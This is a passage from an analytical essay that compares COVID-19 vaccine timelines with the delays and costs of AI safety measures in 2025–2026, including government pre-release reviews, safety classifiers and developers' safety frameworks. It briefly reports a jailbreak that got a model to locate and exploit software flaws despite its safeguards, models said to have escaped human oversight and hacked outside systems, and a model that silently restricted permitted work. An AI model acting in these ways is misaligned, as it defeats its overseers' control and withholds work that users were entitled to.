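| Safety follow-up after the last dose | At least 6 months | Median of 2 months | Shortened, then continued during use |
| FDA review | 8–12 months | 30 November to 18 December | Shortened |
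| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials | Ran at the same time |
| Full licence | Before any sales | 31 January 2022 | Came after use began |

Only the steps that depend on the human body took as long as usual. Volunteers still waited 28 days between their two doses, and side effects took just as long to appear.

Moderna reached its first volunteer in 63 days, according to the dates in *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. It was able to do this because it already had a *platform*, a way of making vaccines that stays the same while the target changes. The platform uses mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make a harmless piece of the virus. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) surveyed the six companies with government contracts and found that all had reused earlier work in this way. One had more than ten earlier animal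 toxicity studies on its platform and decided it did not need new ones. At least half began phase 1 before finishing some of their animal studies, which exposed the first volunteers to some extra risk.

Every company that reached phase 3 started it before phase 1 had ended, but only after seeing early safety and antibody results from a small group. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but in 2020 the review took three weeks.

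The small trials were still useful. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine produced a weak immune response in older people, so in December 2020 the companies put off phase 3 and went back to phase 2. Without the early results, they might have given tens of thousands of volunteers a dose that was too weak.

Companies also saved time by sharing trial sites. The COVID-19 Prevention Network, described in *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*, used existing resources to run phase 3 trials of several vaccines with similar protocols and standardised laboratories. Companies did not each have to build their own network, and the results were easier to compare.

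Regulators then reviewed the evidence as it arrived. In a *rolling review*, a company submits each part of its application as that part is ready, much as fast track allows for drugs. The European Medicines Agency began reviewing Moderna's data on 16 November 2020, two weeks before the final analysis. The FDA also advised on trial designs in advance, which helps explain how it could decide 18 days after Moderna applied.

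### Making doses before the results

A company normally waits for good trial results before it makes a vaccine in bulk, because it would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed. In 2020 companies made millions of doses while the trials were still running, which is called *manufacturing at risk*, so that people could have a working vaccine within days of authorisation. This replaced serial delay with overhead, in the form of money risked on doses that might be wasted, and did not change the evidence the trials produced.

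The public paid for much of that overhead. In May 2020 the US health and defence departments set up Operation Warp Speed, which considered about 100 vaccine candidates (WGCU, 2021) and backed six. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) reports $12.8 billion in awards from March to November 2020 for development and an initial 600 million doses.

Moderna received $430 million for development in April and a contract for 100 million doses in August. The government paid as Moderna met milestones, whether or not the FDA authorised the vaccine, and offered a bonus of $3 a dose, or up to $300 million, for authorisation by the end of January 2021. Pfizer took no development money, and its $1.95 billion contract paid only for doses delivered after authorisation, so Pfizer and its partner BioNTech carried the risk of failure. Their vaccine was still authorised first, a week before Moderna's. A rich company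 with a guaranteed buyer could evidently pay for speed itself, but Moderna, which had no products to sell, might not have been able to.

Excluding Pfizer's share, the government had committed nearly $11 billion to vaccines that might fail, though it could end the contracts early. Its total commitments reached at least $29.8 billion by September 2021, according to GAO, but much of that bought more doses of vaccines the FDA had already authorised. The total therefore overstates the cost of getting vaccines sooner.

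The loss on failed candidates is harder to estimate. The clearest failure was a vaccine from Merck and the non-profit IAVI, which had received an award of $38 million. They dropped it in January 2021 because it did not work well enough (Congressional Research Service, *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*, 2021). The FDA never authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine or the one from Sanofi and GSK. Their awards were $1.6 billion and $2 billion, respectively (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Government's Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*, 2022).

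The loss on these three candidates was therefore at most about $3.6 billion, an eighth of all the awards. The true figure is probably lower, because an award is a commitment rather than a payment, and AstraZeneca's vaccine did work. Other countries used it widely, and the company gave up on a US licence in 2022 because, in its words in Pharma Manufacturing's *AstraZeneca calls it quits on U.S. COVID vax* (2022), American needs "are being met already". (Novavax, with another $1.6 billion, won US authorisation only in July 2022.)

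Hurried manufacturing also caused waste. Emergent BioSolutions, which made the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines under contract in Baltimore, received $330 million of public money, according to Associated Press' *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker*. By August 2022, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) had counted 525 million wasted doses from the plant and blamed poor quality control. GAO associates this danger with crashing a schedule.

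Money could not remove every bottleneck. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, against a goal of 300 million. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and officials acknowledged that vaccine production left less capacity for other life-saving medicines. After the FDA authorised the first vaccines, most people had to wait because doses could not be made fast enough.

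Bringing the vaccines forward by even one month was probably worth more than the $12.8 billion the programme cost. US agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million, so preventing about 1,300 deaths would have justified the spending. More than 90,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in January 2021 alone. Companies selling doses for $12 to $20 could collect only a small part of the benefit of earlier vaccines, which is a good reason for the public to have paid.

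### What the FDA insisted on

The phase 3 trials were large by ordinary standards. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people, and Pfizer raised its target from 30,000 to 44,000 in September, as TribLive reported.

The FDA also set a minimum follow-up period on 6 October 2020, asking for a median of at least two months after the last dose. This meant that at least half the participants had to reach two months. Krause and Gruber, who were senior FDA vaccine officials, justified the period in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) by writing that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks.

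Two months was already a compromise, since the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full licence and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of effectiveness data for its own emergency listing. The FDA was still under pressure to accept less. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) described reports that the White House had blocked the guidance, under which authorisation before the November election was unlikely.

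The requirement for two months of follow-up data caused little delay. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90% effective and applied on 20 November, once it had the required data, so the rule delayed its application by at most 11 days after that result. The rule also applied to competing developers.

### The September pledge

A month before the FDA published its guidance, the heads of nine companies pledged in Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020) to "only submit for approval or emergency use authorization after demonstrating safety and efficacy" in a phase 3 trial that met regulators' requirements. The nine companies included the makers of all six Warp Speed vaccines.

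Dyer's *Covid-19* reports that President Trump had hinted at a vaccine before the election, and that the FDA's commissioner had said the agency might not wait for full phase 3 results. The pledge mattered most then, because even a compliant FDA would have had trouble authorising a vaccine that its maker refused to submit.

Gan's model predicts that a voluntary pledge will collapse, but the vaccine companies' pledge held, and their situation helps explain why. No company could apply to the FDA in secret for long, so rivals would have noticed a breach almost at once, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier to sustain when detection is quick. A company would also have gained little by breaking the pledge. In a poll cited by Dyer, 78% of the public worried that politics was driving vaccine approval, so few people might have taken a vaccine whose maker had skipped the evidence. The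 trials were already under way, and once the FDA had published its guidance, an early application would probably have failed.

The signatories gave up little. They did not promise to publish their data, as Dyer points out, and they could still apply before a trial's scheduled end if the early results were good enough. The pledge also named no minimum follow-up period; the FDA set the two-month minimum.

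### Russia's early approval

Russia approved its own vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, before phase 3 had begun. Its developers had tested it on 76 people. None had a serious reaction, but with so few volunteers the true rate could still have been almost 4%.

The gamble turned out better than it might have. In February 2021 the *Lancet* published results from about 20,000 participants, which put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91.6%. But outside scientists found inconsistencies in the figures and asked for the underlying data. Neither the European Medicines Agency nor the World Health Organization ever approved the vaccine.

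Russia approved Sputnik V four months before the United States authorized a vaccine, but it began mass vaccination in December 2020, the same month as Britain and the United States. Russia had few doses before then, so skipping the large trial saved hardly any time. Skipping it may also have reduced trust in the vaccine. In early 2021, 62% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they did not want Sputnik V, although Russians had other reasons for distrust too.

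### Harms too rare for a trial to find

The large trials missed several rare harms. Within weeks of the first authorisations, US monitors found about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. The phase 3 trials had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Most reactions began within 15 minutes of vaccination, so longer follow-up would not have detected them, though recruiting a broader range of volunteers might have.

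In spring 2021 doctors linked the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines to a dangerous type of blood clot. Both vaccines use a modified adenovirus to carry their genetic instructions. European regulators put the risk from AstraZeneca's at roughly one in 100,000. The company's US trial had 32,449 participants (American Hospital Association, *AstraZeneca preps for EUA application, releases phase 3 U.S. data*, 2021), and two-thirds of them received the vaccine. At that rate, the chance of at least one case among those vaccinated was about 19%. The clots usually appeared within a few weeks, so watching the same people for six months instead of two would barely have changed that chance. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would have required about 300,000 vaccinated volunteers.

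In 2020, a 25-year-old man in Johnson & Johnson's trial developed a rare type of blood clot. The company paused the trial, but investigators could not tell from one case whether the vaccine had caused it. On 13 April 2021, US officials recommended pausing use of the vaccine after six such cases among about 6.8 million doses.

The mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated about 71 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 12 to 15. Pfizer vaccinated about 1,100 children in its trial for that age group, roughly half of them boys, so the trial had a 4% chance of including a case. A longer trial of the same size would have been little more likely to include one, because myocarditis usually appears within a week of the second dose.

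Taking more time to find the right dose might have helped more. One company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the lowest effective dose. GAO does not name the company, but Moderna's dose contained 100 micrograms of mRNA, compared with 30 in Pfizer's, and studies in Canada and the Nordic countries found more myocarditis in young men after Moderna's vaccine. A smaller dose might have caused fewer cases, though the two vaccines also differ in other ways.

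Longer follow-up would have shown how long protection lasts. Pfizer's vaccine was 96% effective in the first two months after the second dose and 84% effective after four months. Companies began offering the vaccine to volunteers in the placebo groups soon after authorisation. Krause and Gruber had warned against treating authorisation as a reason to do this, because vaccinating the placebo groups ends the comparison that shows later harms and fading protection.

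### Unusual advantages

The 340-day schedule depended partly on work done years earlier. Researchers had studied the spike protein, the part of the virus that these vaccines target, in earlier coronaviruses, and a US defence research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for its mRNA platform in 2013. A company starting without that work could not have bought it in 2020, however much it spent.

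Widespread infection also shortened the trials. Moderna's final analysis required enough volunteers to catch COVID-19, and 185 of the roughly 15,000 on placebo did so over an average follow-up of less than three months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken more than two years to collect as many cases, however much the government spent.

Superb planning is a less likely explanation. When GAO checked the programme's schedule in June 2021, it could not find a valid critical path. In one case, a phase 3 trial could have started 667 days late without changing the vaccine's completion date in the schedule. The schedule may have been better in 2020, when the work was easier to schedule.

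The companies also had less pressure than usual to finish first. The US government had agreed to buy 100 million doses from each of the six if its vaccine succeeded, and demand far exceeded supply. Moderna came second by a week and still sold every dose it could make in the months that followed. However, US law protected the companies from most lawsuits over the vaccines, which removed one of the usual reasons for caution and left more of the responsibility with the FDA.

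## Delay and overhead observed at AI developers

The safety delays that AI developers have reported lasted days or weeks, while a typical drug takes more than eight years to get from its first human trial to approval. But a few weeks can matter when a rival model is only days behind. The evidence consists of company announcements, news reports and a few engineering measurements, nearly all since 2025. It includes no matched comparisons like those researchers have made of drugs.

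### A government review of up to 30 days

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Mythos had exposed tens of thousands of flaws, more than software teams could fix before attackers used them. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, then drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release.

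A draft executive order that leaked in May invited companies to give the government access to AI models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that technology companies pushed for 14 days, though ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* attributes that request to only some of them. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* cites industry sources who said many companies wanted a shorter review because models were developing so quickly.

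President Trump called off the signing of the order hours before a planned ceremony, telling reporters that it "could've been a blocker". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had opposed the draft and that OpenAI had supported it. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks then secured a 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

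Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Its 30-day window with the government comes before release to "other trusted partners", who get the model before the public does, though news reports usually described the window as 30 days before public release. A company could therefore spend 30 days with the government and then several weeks with its partners. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised customers to prepare for possible delays.

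The review adds no delay if a company can hand over a nearly finished model and complete its own tests during the review. In August officials made this overlap harder. They showed companies an unpublished framework for the reviews and encouraged them to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A later review is more informative, because further training can change how a model behaves, but it leaves the company with less of its own work to do during the review.

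The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the 30 days. This could slow other projects, since AI developers use their models to build new models. Anthropic said in June that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributed to its codebase, as Quartz (2026) reported.

The review is not a common delay either. Companies can decline it, and the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. Axios' sources also expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

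### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before that framework existed. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the controls were imposed.

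The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, found that several of its older and weaker models could do the same. It also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Customers lost access to the model for 19 days, and it was slightly less useful when it returned because the new filter wrongly flagged more harmless coding requests.

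The safety work may not have taken all 19 days, because Anthropic was also negotiating with the government. If the company had already paid for a way to check nationality, its American customers might have lost no time.

In Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, a source said the White House had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, began a limited preview on 26 June, and released the model generally 13 days later, on 9 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites a report that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives.

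OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this process the default because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. But chief executive Sam Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The request may not account for all 13 days. OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it might have staggered the launch anyway.

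Neither company gained much from the other's delay. Both models were unavailable to the general public from 26 June to 1 July, and Fable 5 was then on sale for eight days before GPT-5.6 was released. The two companies lost similar amounts of time, although the government had not planned a common delay.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its model o3 before the planned release. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for tests that staff already know how to run, but less so for finding abilities that nobody expects.

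OpenAI said it spent "multiple weeks" attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards. It used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours to search automatically for ways around them. That would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips or three days on 10,000, so using more chips can shorten this kind of test. The weeks OpenAI spent on GPT-5.6 and the days it gave some testers of o3 measure different things, so they do not show that testing has become longer again.

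Developers have also postponed releases without any government request. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would delay a downloadable model planned for the following week to run more safety tests. He pointed out that the company could not take the model back once people had copies. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks late.

Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos to find and repair flaws but delayed public access. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for computer security. A limited release like this delays access for most customers but lets some people benefit early. It also gives the developer some experience with the model before strangers can attack it.

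Anthropic accepted overhead on biology requests to avoid delaying Fable 5. At launch, it redirected almost all of these requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general release by "weeks or months". A better filter, introduced on 7 August, 59 days after launch, cut redirected biology requests by about 85%.

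The broad filter therefore let Anthropic launch up to 59 days sooner, although the suspension took away 19 of those days. The gain may have been smaller, because staff might have finished the filter faster if the launch had depended on it. Even after the update, Fable 5 did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so the filter still delayed biologists' use of the model for this work, though it was overhead for most customers.

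### What safety filters cost

Anthropic has published measurements for one important safeguard, its *classifiers*. These are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first version with its successor from January 2026:

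| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It wrongly refused 3,800 of every million harmless requests, compared with 500 for the later version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the later version, notes that the first version's drawbacks limited its practical use.

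Anthropic's researchers first replaced separate filters for requests and answers with one that read both together. This stopped more than half of the attacks that had still succeeded, but increased compute use by 50%. They then added a first filter that used less compute and passed only suspicious conversations to the combined filter. Finally, they based the first filter on signals that the main model already produces while it writes an answer, which took almost no extra compute to read. In 198,000 attempts to break the new system, testers found one serious weakness.

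The later version had much lower overhead than the earlier one and protected better, but Anthropic measured its refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and estimated its compute overhead for Claude Opus 4.0.

They also do not cover Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately blocked a much wider range of harmless requests for that model than in any earlier launch, because it was more dangerous if misused. This fits Jan Leike's expectation that reductions in overhead for one generation of models would not last.

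Users cannot always see such overhead. Fable 5 also restricted help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling users when it did so. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its filters.

Developers disclose much less about how much staff and compute they devote to safety. Anthropic said that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams, which GAO would call crashing the schedule. It did not say how many people worked on the safeguards.

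In the best-known promise of a fixed share for safety work, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI more capable than people. The team had broken up by May 2024, when Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to that amount.

### Days and compute on one scale

Because AI costs are falling, the overhead of a safeguard can be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same score costs about 19% less after a month. A safeguard that adds a share *x* to the cost of running a model therefore sets a developer back by ln(1 + *x*)/ln(13) years. A 25% overhead is equivalent to a delay of 32 days.

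| Safety cost | Reported figure | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 limited to partners | 13 days | 10% more compute |
| Fable 5 suspended | 19 days | 14% more compute |
| Review window in the June order | 30 days | 23% more compute |
| Review window in the May draft | 90 days | 88% more compute |
| First version of the classifiers | 23.7% more compute | 30 days |
| Later version of the classifiers | 1% more compute | 1.4 days |

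On this scale, the overhead of the first classifiers equals a delay about as long as the full 30-day review, and the overhead of the later ones equals less than two days. This conversion depends on Epoch AI's estimate of how fast costs fall. If costs fell only five-fold a year, a 25% overhead would equal 51 days instead of 32.

The conversion between overhead and delay compares a developer with its own past. Rivals' costs fall too, so a developer with a 25% overhead remains 25% more expensive than an otherwise identical competitor, however long it waits. A single delay ends at launch, so overhead and delay are comparable over the long run only if the developer delays every release.

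Customers also experience delay and overhead differently. Someone who needs the model today can pay 25% more for it but cannot buy an unreleased model at any price. The compute figure leaves out wrongful refusals, such as when a doctor's harmless question triggers the filter and the doctor gets a worse answer.

Another way to judge a delay is to compare it with the normal time between products. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days after Fable 5, so a 30-day review would take up about a fifth of that interval. By comparison, the four months that a priority review voucher saves are only 4% of a typical drug's time in trials and review.

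### How much lead there is to spend

Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous high was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2's lead looks like about four months of progress. But on 17 November, eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A large lead in ability can therefore disappear in days if a rival has a similar model almost ready. OpenAI's 13-day wait with GPT-5.6 and the 19 days that Anthropic lost were both longer than those eight days.

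Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. A 30-day review that applies only to closed models would cut that lead by a third, measured by release dates. It may slow development by less, because a company can work on its next model during the review if its staff can still use the one being reviewed.

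Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, asks how much time developers might have to make very capable AI safe. His plans differ in how much political will they require:

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its lead | 2–9 months |
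| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | No set period |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt's personal estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, so the size of the leading company's lead matters a good deal to his argument.

On the public evidence from November 2026, no company had the lead that Plan C requires. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level, and a company that stopped for two months would have expected to fall behind. Their unreleased models, which matter more for Greenblatt's purpose, may have been further apart. But both companies were about three months ahead of the best open-weight model, a lead within Plan C's range. They could have used some of that lead for safety work only if both of them, and any other closed developer close behind, had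 slowed down.

### Commitments with an exit

Several developers have safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous abilities. It can now relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

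The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar reservation. It recommends some protections for the whole industry but says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. It explains that a safeguard does society little good if an equally dangerous model is available without it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had long allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe the company is ahead and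 the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic has promised to delay only when it has a clear lead. A firm in that position usually loses less by waiting than one that is level with its rival, and in November 2026 Anthropic was close to level.

The revisions are documented, but the motive is harder to establish. Competition is a believable reason for giving up a burdensome promise, but a company that simply found the promise inconvenient would probably give the same reason. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses also work mainly in one direction, letting a company loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless without obliging it to tighten them when a rival is careful. In Han's model, by contrast, firms that copy their rivals sustain safety because they copy good behaviour as well as bad.

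### The call to pace the frontier

In 2026 people inside AI companies began to ask for a common slowdown. In June Anthropic called for a way to pause frontier development if necessary, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with no brake pedal. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the shared view that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

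Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Pachocki did not think any laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

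In mid-September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-part plan for regulation. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Amodei argued that models were improving too fast for safeguards and rules to keep up. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology writer Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure could start a race to the bottom. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

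Both criticisms are about who benefits. A shared delay tends to preserve the companies' ranking, which benefits the leader, and American companies were ahead of Chinese ones. But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also want a shared delay, because it would lose more and achieve less by slowing down alone. The proposal is therefore weak evidence about Amodei's motives.

The companies' later conduct also reveals little about their sincerity. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about eight weeks after the essay, and OpenAI released a comparable model within days. This is consistent with wanting to slow down only if rivals did too, but also with not wanting to slow down at all. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting a costly delay while its rivals kept going.

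By contrast, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Even if the report is right, it does not establish that the executives did so because they feared a rival.

The same day, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to check them again, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the results.

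Nearly all of this is overhead. The accord sets no limit on speed and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord may improve safety inside each company, but it does less about the race between them. The accord's auditors report to the board of the company they examine, so rivals would not quickly see how fast that company is moving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing this quickly helps to sustain restraint.

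## Ways to shorten an AI safety delay

Drugmakers and regulators have found several ways to shorten delays without dropping the checks that cause them. Whether AI developers can use the same methods depends partly on how closely an AI model resembles a drug.

### How far a model resembles a drug

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, had already examined that idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that it works for drugs because they meet conditions that AI does not yet meet.

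A drug stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, but a developer or customer can change an AI model's behaviour after testing by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it act by itself. A regulator then has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Evidence is also harder to pool than it is for a drug, because a thousand reports about an AI model may concern dozens of versions.

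Drug reviewers also know where to look for most harms. Many drugs strain the liver, so trials measure liver damage and statisticians can estimate how common it is. Nobody has a comparable list of likely harms for AI. Testers can attack a model and record what goes wrong, but they mostly try attacks they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial firms before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

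A low failure rate is less reassuring for AI than for drugs. Testers who made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's later classifiers found one serious weakness. A side effect that affected one patient in 198,000 would be very rare, but an attacker who finds a weakness can use it again and tell others about it.

A drug that fails its trials is usually shelved, but a thief could copy an unsafe AI model, or another developer could build a similar one in a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs. They see a hopeful precedent in Europe, which used to have looser drug rules than the United States and tightened them instead of starting a race to the bottom.

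Waiting is easier for drugmakers because US law can extend a drug's patent to make up for part of the time lost before approval. An AI developer has no comparable protection for a model, and a rival may match it within days. AI products also become outdated quickly, so a delay of a few weeks matters more to an AI developer than to most drugmakers.

An AI model can also do harm before it is sold, because developers use unreleased models for coding and experiments. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of campaign groups cited models that had escaped human oversight and asked for more examination before companies use models internally (ARI, 2026). The FDA does a similar early check on drugs, with a 30-day review before the first human trial. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers it practical, at least in principle, to evaluate a model before it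 helps build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria. Checks before internal use would also hurt developers more than a delay in sales alone, because they would slow research on the next model.

These differences mean that AI tests cannot yet be as conclusive as drug trials. The differences matter less for scheduling, since tests that do not depend on each other can run at the same time in both fields. Carpenter and Ezell also think that regulators could overcome some of the obstacles with experience. When US drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could not block most drugs before they were sold, and the system took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is dangerous if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

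### The dispute over licensing

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale. The company cannot earn money from the product until the regulator approves it, so it has a strong reason to supply evidence. The regulator's powers weaken once the product is in use, as the slow change to the Vioxx label showed. The institute also credits the FDA with making companies find out how their drugs work, and thinks AI companies need the same pressure.

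However, the institute did not endorse a new agency. It thought FDA-style approval suited particular uses of AI, such as hiring tools, better than the general models behind them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that a vetting agency would serve established companies, punish those the government disliked and create legal uncertainty. It cited the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, where nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. But it preferred even the FDA's process to the White House's, because the FDA has to give technical reasons and companies have some due process. It asked Congress for a law covering only significant risks. Much of its complaint is therefore about secrecy and unchecked discretion, which a well-drafted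 licensing law could reduce.

Secrecy probably also lengthens the delay, since Stern's study of medical devices found that published guidelines shortened the wait for pioneers. The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were the big ones. Publishing the criteria would let smaller developers prepare too, though regulators would have to keep some test questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

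R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* objected in 2023 that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many formal assessments would be out of date before they were finished. That is a good argument against fully reviewing every update, but a regulator could reserve full reviews for large changes. The article also warned that established companies would welcome rules that raised their rivals' costs. Exempting less capable models would protect most small firms, but not those whose models were capable enough to need a review. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that such firms lack the lawyers and security staff of the large laboratories.

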